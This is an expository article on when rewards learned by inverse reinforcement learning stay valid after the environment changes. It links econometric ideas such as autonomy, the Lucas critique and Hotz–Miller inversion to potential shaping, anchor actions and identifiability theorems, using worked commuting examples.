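# When a learned reward function stays valid after the environment changes

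## Structural parameters, reduced forms and learned rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a group of machine-learning methods that use people's behaviour to infer what they want. The input is a record of behaviour, such as the roads that drivers took to work. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation to represent its immediate worth to the person choosing it. A computer can then search for the behaviour that collects the most reward, often under conditions the original people never faced, such as in another city or in the same city with a bridge closed. Dynamic discrete choice, a closely related method in economics, is more than a decade older.

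Both methods assume that when circumstances change, people's preferences stay the same, or at least change more slowly. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical economic example. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data cannot show what Danes would do under a much lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how the car market would look at other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and cut emissions. This forecast is reliable only if the estimated preferences would still be right under the new taxes.

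### Autonomy, untried taxes and the Lucas critique

Economists were worrying about this assumption in the 1940s. *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (Haavelmo, 1944) gives the example of a driver who records a car's top speed at each position of the gas pedal on a flat, dry road. The resulting curve can be very accurate, and good enough for holding the car at a chosen speed. But it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as some working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold after such a change. Haavelmo called this property *autonomy*, a term borrowed from the economist Ragnar Frisch.

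A relation's autonomy is defined over every structure the economy could conceivably have, where a structure is a complete set of relations covering how households spend, how firms produce and what the law allows. A relation holds in some of these structures and fails in others. The larger the class in which it holds, the more autonomous it is. Combining several relations produces what Haavelmo called a *confluent* relation, which usually has less autonomy than the relations it combines and never has more. The pedal curve is confluent because it depends on the engine, the tyres and the road.

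Whether a relation is autonomous cannot be determined from its equation or from how well it fits past data. Haavelmo illustrated this with a small model of bank lending, in which the gap between investment and saving is proportional to the gap between the banks' interest rate and the "normal" rate at which investment and saving would balance. In one version of the model, this follows from how savers and borrowers behave, so it holds whatever rates the banks set. In the other, both gaps happen to follow straight-line trends, which also makes their ratio constant. The two equations look identical, but only the first can be used to forecast the effect of a new interest rate, a property that, in Haavelmo's words, "cannot be found by looking at the equation". Decades of good fit don't establish autonomy either, since the relation may have held only because nothing that would break it has happened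 yet.

In 1953 Jacob Marschak asked when a forecaster needs autonomous relations. According to *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999), the answer depends on whether anyone has tried the intervention before. (An *intervention* here is a government measure. Economists usually call it a "policy", but that word means something else in machine learning.) If a government has already used the measure and the forecaster can adjust for other circumstances, the forecaster can rely on what happened last time. The *reduced form* is then enough. It is a set of equations that give prices and quantities directly from outside circumstances such as weather and income, without separating the behaviour of buyers from that of sellers.

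Marschak's example was a commodity tax that nobody had tried. In a made-up market, buyers demand 100 units minus twice the price they pay, and sellers supply three times the price they receive. Without a tax, the price settles at 20 and buyers take 60 units. A reduced form fitted in tax-free years has no term for a tax, so it cannot predict the tax's effect. Someone who knows the two curves separately can add a 50% tax to the seller's price and solve again, finding that sellers receive about 16.7, buyers pay 25, and sales fall to 50 units.

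Besides knowing the curves, Marschak had to assume that buyers respond to a price rise caused by a tax as they responded to earlier price rises with other causes, and that the curves stay straight beyond the prices seen so far. Heckman argues that no econometric model can forecast the result of a new intervention without some such link to past variation. He gives the example of a tax that varies at random in an economy where there has never been uncertainty of that kind.

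Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, credited Marschak in a footnote and added something that matters a great deal for learned rewards: people look ahead, so their habits contain a forecast of their surroundings. The simplest case in the paper is about household spending. A consumer spends a fraction k of *permanent income*, the steady income that would be worth as much as the uneven stream the consumer expects. Actual income has a lasting part that drifts and a passing part that comes and goes. The consumer sees only the total, and the best forecast of future income is then an average of past incomes in which each earlier year counts λ times as much as the one after it. An econometrician who watches this consumer for long enough will find that the following equation fits very well, where c is consumption, y is income and β is the weight on next year relative to this year:

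c(t) = k(1 − β) y(t) + kβ(1 − λ) [y(t) + λ y(t−1) + λ² y(t−2) + …] + noise

Now the government announces a permanent supplement of 100 a year. The consumer knows that permanent income has risen by 100 and spends 100 × k more from the first year. The fitted equation treats the supplement like any other rise in income, which might well be temporary. With illustrative values of k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and λ = 0.6, actual spending rises by 90 immediately, while the equation predicts a rise of 39 in the first year, 59 in the second and 72 in the third. The error dies away in this case, but Lucas shows that if the supplement grows exponentially, the forecast generally stays wrong however long one waits.

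Only the income process, which λ describes, changed; the consumer's tastes stayed the same. The fitted coefficients had mixed facts about the consumer (k and β) with a fact about the environment (λ), so the equation was confluent in Haavelmo's sense. The resulting errors can be large. Lucas compared forecasts that treat a tax credit on business investment as permanent with how firms should respond if the credit is typically off for five years and then on for one. Switching on the temporary credit had about 4.5 times the forecast effect, because firms hurry to invest while it lasts.

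Lucas's calculation requires that the consumer understand the new rule and that the forecaster know this, so knowing preferences is not enough to predict behaviour. Lucas saw no way to apply even the correct theory of consumption to unannounced or deliberately confusing interventions. How much of the instability in the economic models of the time came from this source is a separate question, and Heckman describes the evidence as controversial.

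### The decision model and what a copy of behaviour leaves out

Dynamic discrete choice and IRL share one model of a decision-maker, the Markov decision process. Its parts are:

- states s, which describe the situation, and actions a, the options available in it;
- a transition law p(s′|s,a), the probability that state s′ comes next after action a in state s;
- a reward r(s,a), the immediate worth of the action to the decision-maker;
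- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, the weight on a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.

The *environment* is everything that decides what follows from an action: the states, the available actions and the transition law. A *policy* π(a|s) is a decision rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* V(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that the decision-maker can expect from state s onward. The worth of an action, everything included, is then

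Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states. Reward and value are easy to confuse in ordinary speech ("how good is it to be on the motorway?"), but only value has the transition law inside it.

Suppose a driver chooses each morning between a toll motorway and side roads. The toll is worth −1 unit. Arriving on time is worth 4 units, already discounted to the moment of choice, and arriving late is worth nothing. The motorway gets the driver there on time with probability 0.9, the side roads with probability 0.4. So Q is −1 + 3.6 = 2.6 for the motorway and 1.6 for the side roads. The driver takes the motorway on 73% of mornings, which follows from the logit rule below.

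Then roadworks cut the motorway's chance of an on-time arrival to 0.5. A machine that copied the driver's policy still picks the motorway 73% of the time. A machine that learned the reward correctly and is given the new probability recomputes Q for the motorway as 1.0, against 1.6 for the other route, and its predicted share for the motorway falls to 35%.

Copying of this kind is called imitation learning, and Rawat and Rust note that it relates to IRL as reduced-form econometrics relates to structural econometrics. A policy summarises behaviour without separating tastes from surroundings. A reward function is a candidate *structural parameter*, a quantity assumed to stay the same when an intervention or the environment changes. A copied policy could still handle new roadworks if the old data included plenty of mornings with roadworks and the copier recorded them as part of the state. Marschak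 made the same point about interventions that have been tried before.

Calling a parameter structural is a hypothesis that it will stay fixed, and estimating the parameter does not make the hypothesis true. An analyst could treat the whole commute as a single step and report that the motorway has a "reward" of 2.6 and the side roads 1.6. This would fit the driver's morning choices exactly as well as the account that includes tolls and lateness. But 2.6 is a confluent number that combines the driver's tastes with traffic conditions, so it becomes wrong when the roadworks start. The more careful account has the same weakness. Punctuality may be worth 4 units only because the employer docks pay for lateness, in which case a move to flexible hours would change that value too. Haavelmo conceded that any economic relation might follow from something more basic, and that finding the autonomous ones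 takes factual knowledge as well as mathematics.

Heckman (2010) explains in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* that a structural relation originally meant one that was invariant to a particular class of interventions and could be used for forecasts within that class. Economists now tend to use the word more loosely, for any explicit model with parameters. In the older sense, a reward is structural only with respect to a specified class of changes. Behaviour in a single environment also leaves some of the reward undetermined. Potential shaping, which adds the discounted expected potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one, changes the reward without changing behaviour in that environment, but it can change behaviour under a new transition law.

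### Why two fields arrived at the same formula

In the model so far, a decision-maker who maximises Q always takes the same action in the same state, unless two actions tie exactly. Real people don't behave this consistently. The two fields dealt with this differently but ended up with the same equation.

In dynamic discrete choice, the driver sees things that the analyst does not: a headache, a podcast to finish, a parcel to drop off. Each action gets an extra reward ε(a), a random shock that the driver observes before choosing, and the driver takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and scale σ, the analyst sees each action with probability

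π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. This is the *logit rule*, which machine-learning researchers call softmax. With σ = 1, a gap of 1.0 between the two roads gives the 73% above. As σ shrinks towards zero, the better action takes the whole share. The value of a state also has a closed form, σ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ), and this takes the place of the plain maximum when the analyst works out V and hence Q.

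Maximum-entropy IRL replaces the hidden shocks with a bonus for randomness, equal to σ times the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The decision-maker chooses action probabilities to maximise Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) plus the bonus. At the optimum, Q(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) must be the same for every action, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one action to another would increase the total. Rearranging this condition gives the logit rule, and substituting that rule into the objective gives the same closed form for the value.

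The agreement follows from an identity that Rawat and Rust point to: the average shock when someone chooses action a is −σ log π(a|s). Our driver's average shock is 0.31 on motorway mornings and 1.31 on side-road mornings, because it takes a larger shock to make the driver choose the road that is usually worse. Averaged over all mornings, the shock is 0.58, which is exactly the entropy bonus. IRL researchers therefore interpret the same quantity as a taste for randomness that econometricians interpret as reward they could not see.

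Rawat and Rust, writing from the econometric side, doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, and hidden shocks do seem the more natural explanation for commuters. But they describe the Gumbel distribution and the independence of the shocks over time as restrictive assumptions that keep the computation manageable. The scale σ must also stay fixed for the formula to work in a new environment.

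### Kinds of change

*Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023) distinguishes between using what is known about an intervention in one environment to predict its effects in another and forecasting the effects of an intervention that no one has experienced. For a learned reward, it helps to divide the cases further by which part of the decision model changes.

The mildest change is in where people start or how often each situation comes up. For example, more mornings may be wet, but rain slows traffic as much as it did before. Because the reward and the transition law are the same, the right action in each state is also the same, and a copied policy stays correct wherever the data were plentiful. It is less reliable in states that used to be rare, because there were few examples to copy.

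A forecaster can calculate how much a known payment or charge changes the reward, at least in money. If one toll is worth one unit of reward, doubling the toll lowers the motorway's Q from 2.6 to 1.6, and the driver should split evenly between the two roads. The exchange rate between money and reward has to come from past variation in tolls or fuel prices, or from an assumption, as in Marschak's tax problem.

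When the transition law changes, as with the roadworks, everything that depended on V needs recomputing. The choice of model then also depends on whether the aim is to predict the driver or to act for the driver. On the first morning, a driver who hasn't heard about the roadworks will behave as before, so the copied policy will predict the driver's behavior better than the structural model using the true odds. A navigation system choosing the route for the driver should still use the true odds.

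New actions or states are harder because there is no behaviour towards them to observe yet. Suppose a railway opens. One approach, which Heckman traces to Kelvin Lancaster, describes a new good as a new bundle of old characteristics (cost, speed, comfort) and estimates what people will give up for each. The logit rule also assumes that the train takes trips from the existing roads in proportion to their shares. If the train takes 20% of trips, the two roads keep their old 73:27 ratio and end up with about 58% and 22%, even if the train is a close substitute for the motorway and hardly competes with the side roads.

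Finally, the people may change, or the decision may pass to someone else. Other drivers may have different rewards. If a machine takes over the choice, the old behaviour can be a bad guide even when the reward is exactly right, depending on which reading of the logit rule is correct. If the driver's variation before the roadworks came from hidden shocks, the driver was getting 2.91 units on average, because the side-road mornings were the ones with a reason for taking the side roads. A machine that reproduces the 73:27 split by tossing a weighted coin has no access to those reasons and gets only 2.33. It would do better to take the motorway every day, for 2.6. If the driver instead valued randomness for its own sake, tossing the coin would be worth the full 2.91, and the machine should keep doing it. Records of which road the driver took cannot show which reading is right.

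## Theory: what behaviour in one environment reveals

Suppose an analyst has watched someone long enough to know, with negligible sampling error, how often the person takes each action in each state. The analyst also knows the transition law and the discount factor, and correctly assumes the logit rule. Many different rewards still explain the behaviour perfectly, and they can lead to opposite predictions once the transition law changes. Economists would say that the reward is not *identified*, meaning that unlimited data and the stated assumptions leave more than one possible value for it.

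### From choice frequencies to gaps in Q

Take the logit rule for two actions a and b in the same state, and divide one probability by the other. Both have the same denominator, which cancels. Taking logarithms then gives

σ log[π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

For our driver, the logarithm of 73/27 is about 1.0, which is the gap between the two Q values of 2.6 and 1.6. But it is also the gap between 102.6 and 101.6. Adding the same amount to the Q of every action in a state multiplies the top and bottom of the logit formula by the same factor, so the frequencies stay as they were. (Doubling σ and all the rewards together doesn't change behaviour either. Analysts therefore fix σ by convention, and from here on it equals 1.)

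Econometricians call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, after Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who introduced it in 1993. The inversion works only because people are a little inconsistent. If the driver took the motorway every day, the analyst would learn that its Q was higher but not by how much.

Early IRL dealt with exactly that case. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for a person who takes action a₁ in every state and whose reward depends only on the state. For every other action a,

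(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − βP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities under the two actions. The product (I − βP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who always takes a₁. The condition therefore requires a₁ to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell chose among the remaining rewards by looking for one that made the observed policy outperform the alternatives by a wide margin. This produces a single reward, but the person's behaviour gives no reason to prefer it to the others that fit.

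### Potential shaping

With logit behaviour the analyst has the exact gaps in Q, which is much more information. To get from there to the reward, rearrange the definition of Q:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Now pick any number h(s) for each state and lower the Q of every action in that state by h(s). The choice frequencies don't change. The value, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b), also falls by exactly h(s), because the common factor comes out of the sum. Putting the lowered Q and V into the equation gives a different reward:

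r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s).

This is potential shaping, and h is the potential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves the result in the reverse direction, starting with the shaped reward and checking that the shifted Q solves its equations. Because β is below 1, those equations have only one solution. A person whose reward was r_h would therefore behave exactly as the analyst observed, whatever h is.

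Along a path, the extra terms cancel except for −h of the starting state, which no later choice can affect. Entering a state adds β times its potential to the person's reward, and the next step subtracts the full potential. Because a reward one step later counts for β times as much, these two amounts cancel.

No other rewards fit. If two rewards produce the same frequencies, they have the same differences in Q between actions, so in each state their Qs differ by the same number, h(s), for every action, and the derivation above applies again. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows exactly how far dynamic discrete choice models fall short of identification, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves the corresponding result for maximum-entropy IRL.

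Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k unknown numbers. The action frequencies in each state add up to one, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state. For any value function an analyst chooses, exactly one reward produces both that value function and the observed policy.

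Machine-learning researchers first studied potential shaping to address a more practical problem. Programmers often give a learning machine extra rewards during training, for instance for getting closer to a goal, and some of these had led machines to learn the wrong behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that extra rewards built from a potential never change which policies are optimal. Unless the programmer knows more about the environment, no other change except rescaling the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Programmers can use potential shaping to speed up learning, but in IRL the same invariance prevents the analyst from telling the original reward from the shaped one.

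### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

A perfect fit proves little, as we can see by setting h equal to the value function V. The shaped reward is then r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s), which is Q(s,a) − V(s), and by the logit rule this equals log π(a|s). The analyst can therefore use the logarithm of each observed frequency as the reward. Our driver would have a reward of −0.31 for the motorway and −1.31 for the side roads. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator, and it fits any record of behaviour perfectly.

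Under this reward every state has a value of zero, because the exponential of log π is π, the probabilities in a state sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. So Q equals the reward, and future states don't affect the choice. None of this arithmetic involves the transition law, so the same holds under any other law. Optimising this reward therefore reproduces the copied policy, including its mistake after the roadworks.

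Some real methods come close to this. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly model the people they learn from as short-sighted, with action probabilities proportional to the exponential of the immediate reward. The rewards such a method infers would be confluent in Haavelmo's sense.

### A walk to the station

A small example with β = 0.9 shows what can go wrong. A traveller at home can stay, which pays 0, or walk to the station, which pays −1. At the station, waiting pays 0, while boarding the train pays 10 and takes the traveller to work, worth 0 from then on. To keep the numbers simple, the traveller always takes the action with the higher Q. (The shaping formula holds for this kind of behaviour as well.)

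In this example, h(station) = 10 and h = 0 at home and at work. The table compares the true reward with the shaped one, which an IRL algorithm could just as well have learned.

| State and action | Leads to | True reward | Learned reward | True Q | Learned Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home: stay | home | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Home: walk | station | −1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Station: wait | station | 0 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
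| Station: board | work | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The traveller makes the same choices by the same margins under both rewards. Walking beats staying by 0.8, and boarding beats waiting by 1. The motives are very different, though. Under the true reward, the traveller mildly dislikes walking to the station but does it to catch a train they value, while under the learned reward they enjoy the walk and get nothing from the train.

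Then someone closes the path, so anyone who sets out ends up back at home. Under the true reward, the traveller should stay at home, because each walk has a reward of −1 and no longer leads anywhere. Under the learned reward, each walk has a reward of 8, so the best plan is to keep walking for ever, for an expected total of 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. Under the true reward, this plan gives a total of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

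The learned reward of 8 is the true reward of −1 plus a bonus of 0.9 × 10, the discounted potential of the station. In the old environment, the traveller always reached the station, where boarding cancelled the bonus by giving a reward of 0 instead of 10. With the path closed, the traveller receives the bonus on every attempt but never reaches the station, so the bonus is never cancelled.

Attaching the reward to the state that actually follows, so that 8 is the reward for walking *and arriving at the station*, does not solve this problem for an analyst who has only the old data. Ng, Harada and Russell studied shaping in this form, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged under every transition law. Applied to the closed path, the formula correctly gives −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1 for walking and arriving at home. But the analyst doesn't have the true reward to put into the formula, and nobody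 in the old data walked and arrived at home, so any number for that event would fit.

### Anchor actions

Econometricians usually solve this by assuming that they know the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, in every state. This supplies the n missing facts, one for each state.

Magnac and Thesmar showed that an anchor in every state identifies the whole reward, and Kang sets out the proof in three steps. Write a₀ for the anchor. The logit rule gives Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s), and the definition of Q gives Q(s,a₀) = r(s,a₀) + β Σ p(s′|s,a₀) V(s′). Setting the two equal gives

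V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + β Σ p(s′|s,a₀) V(s′).

The analyst knows everything in this equation except V. Each state has one such linear equation, and together the equations have a single solution because β is below 1. In the second step, V gives the Q of the anchor, and the log-odds formula then gives the Q of every other action. The last step subtracts β times the expected next value from each Q, which leaves the reward.

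At the station, suppose the analyst knows that waiting pays 0. The shaped reward for waiting is 0.9h(station) − h(station), or −0.1h(station), so h(station) has to be 0. This rules out the misleading reward in the table. The potential of home is still free, so the analyst needs an anchor there too, such as the fact that staying pays 0. (The example already takes the worth of being at work as known.)

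A wrong anchor can lead to a wrong reward. Suppose an analyst assumes that waiting on a draughty platform gives the traveller a reward of −1, when the traveller doesn't mind it. Then −0.1h(station) = −1, so h(station) = 10, and the analyst arrives at exactly the learned reward in the table. This reward matches all the old behaviour, so no test on data from the old environment could expose the mistake. Under this reward, the traveller would walk for ever after the path closes.

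The analyst's error of 1 about waiting also causes larger errors, of 9 about walking and 10 about boarding. Waiting leads back to the same platform, where the same mistake applies again, so the errors add up to 1/(1 − β) times the original one, or 100 times if β = 0.99.

Researchers differ on how much an anchor assumes. Kang describes it as a normalisation and not a restriction, since a model with an anchor can still fit any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for predictions in a new environment.

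An error about the anchor's reward does no harm, however, if it is the same in every state, because it only adds a constant to every reward, which doesn't affect behaviour in any environment. The error does harm when the anchor's true reward varies from state to state and the analyst has missed it. A good anchor is therefore an action whose reward is about the same in every state. Kang's example is John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine, which uses replacement as the anchor and specifies its cost as part of the model. That seems reasonable, because a new engine should cost about the same however worn out the old one is.

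Rawat and Rust describe a more recent case, in which Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who read fiction in instalments. They assumed that a reader who gives up on a series gets nothing from it afterwards. This is plausible too, but it would be wrong in the harmful way if giving up after a cliffhanger felt worse than giving up after a dull chapter.

Analysts can also restrict the form of the reward instead of fixing the reward of one action in each state. Many econometric models write the reward as a formula with a few unknown coefficients, and some IRL methods require it to depend only on the state. Kang shows that a state-only reward is identified up to a constant if only constant potentials add the same amount to every action within each state.

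The station example meets this condition, so the method would give a unique but wrong answer. Setting h to 10 at home, 11.1 at the station and 0 at work turns the true reward into −1 for both actions at home and about −1.1 for both at the station. This reward depends only on the state and fits all the behaviour. A traveller who dislikes both home and the station would therefore explain the data just as well as one who likes the train. When the path closes, staying and walking are equally good under this reward, because it no longer includes the cost of walking.

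### The discount factor

So far the analyst has known β. In practice, analysts usually assume a value, and they cannot check it from choice frequencies alone. The log-policy reward shows why, because it gives every state a value of zero and so fits the data perfectly with any β, including zero. The same choices could come from someone who plans years ahead or someone who ignores the future. Rawat and Rust report that Abbring and Daljord (2020) identified the discount factor only by placing certain restrictions on the reward and assuming that people's beliefs about the transition law are correct.

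Learning a reward with one discount factor and then using it with another causes a separate problem. The amount added for entering a state still contains the old factor, but the amount subtracted one step later is now discounted by the new one, so the two no longer cancel.

### What single-environment data cannot guarantee

The station is only one example. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied more generally when behaviour in one environment guarantees that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward in another. They showed that there is no such guarantee if the transition law or the discount factor differs between the environments, but that the guarantee is automatic if only the distribution of starting states differs.

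Their results cover the three models of behaviour that IRL researchers use most: exact optimality, the maximum-entropy model and *Boltzmann rationality*. The maximum-entropy model gives the logit rule used here. Boltzmann rationality applies the logit formula to the Q values of someone who expects to choose perfectly from the next step onward. Rewards in their framework can depend on the next state as well as on the present state and action, which adds a further ambiguity. Raising the reward for one possible next state and lowering it for another leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as the average reward under the old transition law stays the same.

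In Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an example shows how this breaks transfer. An agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap around. The floor is slippery, so an agent that goes right lands on the square to the right or on one of the two diagonal squares beside it, with equal probability. Suppose one reward pays 3 for landing directly to the right and nothing for the diagonals. Another pays −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for each of the right-hand diagonals. Both average 1 for going right. With the signs reversed for moves to the left, the two rewards produce identical behaviour on the slippery floor. Once the floor is dry and the agent always lands where it aims, the first reward sends it right and the second sends it left. (The particular payments here are illustrative.)

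By the theorem, something of this kind is possible whenever the new transition law differs from the old one, even in only one state. The result for discount factors also requires at least one state in which the choice of action affects what comes next. Otherwise the person never has to weigh a small reward now against a larger one later, and β doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

In 2024, Skalse and Abate used a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two rewards rank policies. They proved that rewards that fit the same behaviour can be a full 1 apart under any new transition law, however close to the old one, or under a new discount factor. In 2023 they had presumed that a small change in the environment would do only a little damage, and had left the question for later work.

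In the station example, if h(station) is −1,000 instead of 10, the learned reward is −901 for walking, 100 for waiting and 1,010 for boarding. The learned Q of walking is still 8 in the original environment. If the discount factor falls from 0.90 to 0.89, it drops to −2.1, and staying at home for ever looks better. If the discount factor stays at 0.90 but the path leads the traveller back home on one morning in a hundred, the learned Q drops to −1.1, and staying at home again looks better. The true Q of walking remains close to 8 in both cases.

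Rewards of 1,010 for boarding a train and −901 for the walk are implausible for this traveller. The theorems concern the worst reward that fits the behaviour, and an analyst with even a rough idea of sensible magnitudes could reject this one. If the potential can vary only within a modest range, a slight change in the transition law can produce only a slight error at each step. The result for small changes is therefore less alarming where there is good reason to keep the rewards moderate. Moderate rewards don't give the same protection against large changes. The closed path example needed a potential of only 10, and every number in its learned reward looked reasonable.

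A new starting distribution is harmless because it leaves the best action in each state unchanged. The analyst must still have seen what the person does in every state, so Skalse and Abate assume that every state is reachable in the original environment.

They also assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data and, for the transfer results, a correct model of how the person chooses. Most importantly, they allow any reward function. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold if the analyst knows more about the reward. For example, if only one transition carries reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, so using the wrong one does no harm. Correct anchor actions help in the same way, by ruling out reward functions that would have failed. The other way to rule them out is to observe the same person in a second environment.

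## Theory: what observation in several environments adds

A second environment helps because potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only under the transition law used to construct it. Under any other law, adding the same shaping term to the reward would usually change how people act.

Suppose the traveller who can stay at home or walk to the station now follows the logit rule, so the analyst sees how often each action occurs. The analyst knows that the rewards for staying at home and being at work are 0, which sets the potentials of home and work to 0. The reward for walking must then be −1 + 0.9h(station), where h(station) is still unknown. While the path is open, h(station) = 0 and h(station) = 10 both predict that the traveller sets out on 59% of mornings.

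When the path is closed, walking and staying both end at home. The value of being at home next is part of both Qs, so it cancels from the log-odds:

log[π(walk|home) / π(stay|home)] = r(home, walk) − r(home, stay).

If the traveller now sets out on 27% of mornings, the log-odds of setting out are −1, so the reward for walking is −1. Then −1 + 0.9h(station) = −1, so h(station) must be 0. A traveller whose reward for walking was the misleading 8 would have set out on all but about one morning in 3,000.

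### The two-environment theorem and how to check it

Cao and colleagues proved the general result. Suppose two people share a reward but face different transition laws p₁ and p₂, different discount factors β₁ and β₂, or both. An error in the learned reward can survive both sets of data only if it is a shaping term in both environments, built from some potential h₁ in one and some potential h₂ in the other:

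β₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) h₁(s′) − h₁(s) = β₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a) h₂(s′) − h₂(s), for every s and a.

Constant potentials can always satisfy this equation. If only constant potentials satisfy it, Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments *value-distinguishing*. By the theorem, the two people's behaviour then identifies their reward up to a constant.

The definition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. In each environment the reward equals log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′). Because the reward is the same in both, the two expressions must be equal:

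V₁(s) − β₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′) − V₂(s) + β₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′) = log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s).

The analyst knows the right-hand side. With n states and k actions, there are n × k such equations and 2n unknowns, one value per state in each environment. The *rank* of the system is the number of independent constraints it places on the unknowns. It can't exceed 2n − 1, because of the free constant. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1.

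The station example has three states, so it needs a rank of 5, but the open and closed paths together give only 4. The closed path ties the potential of the station to that of home but leaves the potential of work free. The analyst resolved this by assuming that the reward for being at work is 0.

A strike could supply the missing constraint. Suppose the train also stays at the platform in the second environment, and the analyst can watch travellers who are already at the station. If they board and wait equally often, boarding carries no reward. The 10 units in the original example must then have come from being at work, at about 1.1 per period from then on. That reward would fit all the behaviour on normal days, and the observations from the strike would show that the assumption about work was wrong.

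Pairs of laws drawn at random tend to pass the test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 examples with 18 states and 5 actions, and every one reached the required rank of 35. They also tried a grid of 100 squares where the agent's moves went astray with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other, and that difference was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Real environments often differ in only a few respects, as the open and closed paths do, so it is worth computing the rank rather than assuming they pass.

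Observing behaviour under two discount factors can also distinguish the true reward from the misleading one, without any change in the transition law. The two rewards predict identical behaviour at β = 0.9. At β = 0.5, the traveller cares less about a train that is still a walk away, and sets out on 87% of mornings under the true reward but 98% under the misleading one. The analyst has to know both discount factors to use this method.

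Observing two environments also lets us test whether the reward is the same in both. With only one environment, some reward always fits the data. On a grid of 49 squares with 5 actions, two environments give 245 equations, of which at most 97 can be independent. A single reward can therefore explain both sets of behaviour under the assumed model only if the observed action frequencies satisfy at least 148 further conditions. If they don't, the reward may differ between the environments, the assumed transition law may be wrong, or the behaviour may not follow the logit rule.

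### Variables that nobody can influence

Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if part of the state is *exogenous*, meaning that it changes regardless of what the person does. The weather is an example, because tomorrow's weather depends on today's but not on the person's actions. The result holds even if the weather follows a different law in each environment.

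For example, adding 5 to the reward of every action on sunny days makes those days more rewarding, but people make the same choices in every environment because they can't control the weather. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions as long as the weather stays outside people's control. It would matter for predicting who will move to a sunnier town, or for adding up how well off people are.

Exogenous variables are common in economics. Rolland and colleagues used a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates regardless of what it does. The model had 400 states, and the two environments differed only in how volatile productivity was. The rank was 552, below the required 799.

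Even so, every reward that fitted both environments gave the right policy in a third one, where the shocks were 15 times as large as in the more volatile of the first two. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when watching someone in the third environment would not narrow down the reward further. They could also identify the firm's reward completely by assuming it was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment.

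### Why the impossibility results still hold

The two-environment theorem is consistent with Skalse and Abate's impossibility result for a single environment, because it uses data from a second environment. Both results hold because each transition law has its own set of shaping terms.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that for a learned reward to give the right policy under new transition laws in general, an analyst must know the reward up to a constant. Observing behavior in two suitable environments can determine the reward to that degree, but observing only one can't without further assumptions.

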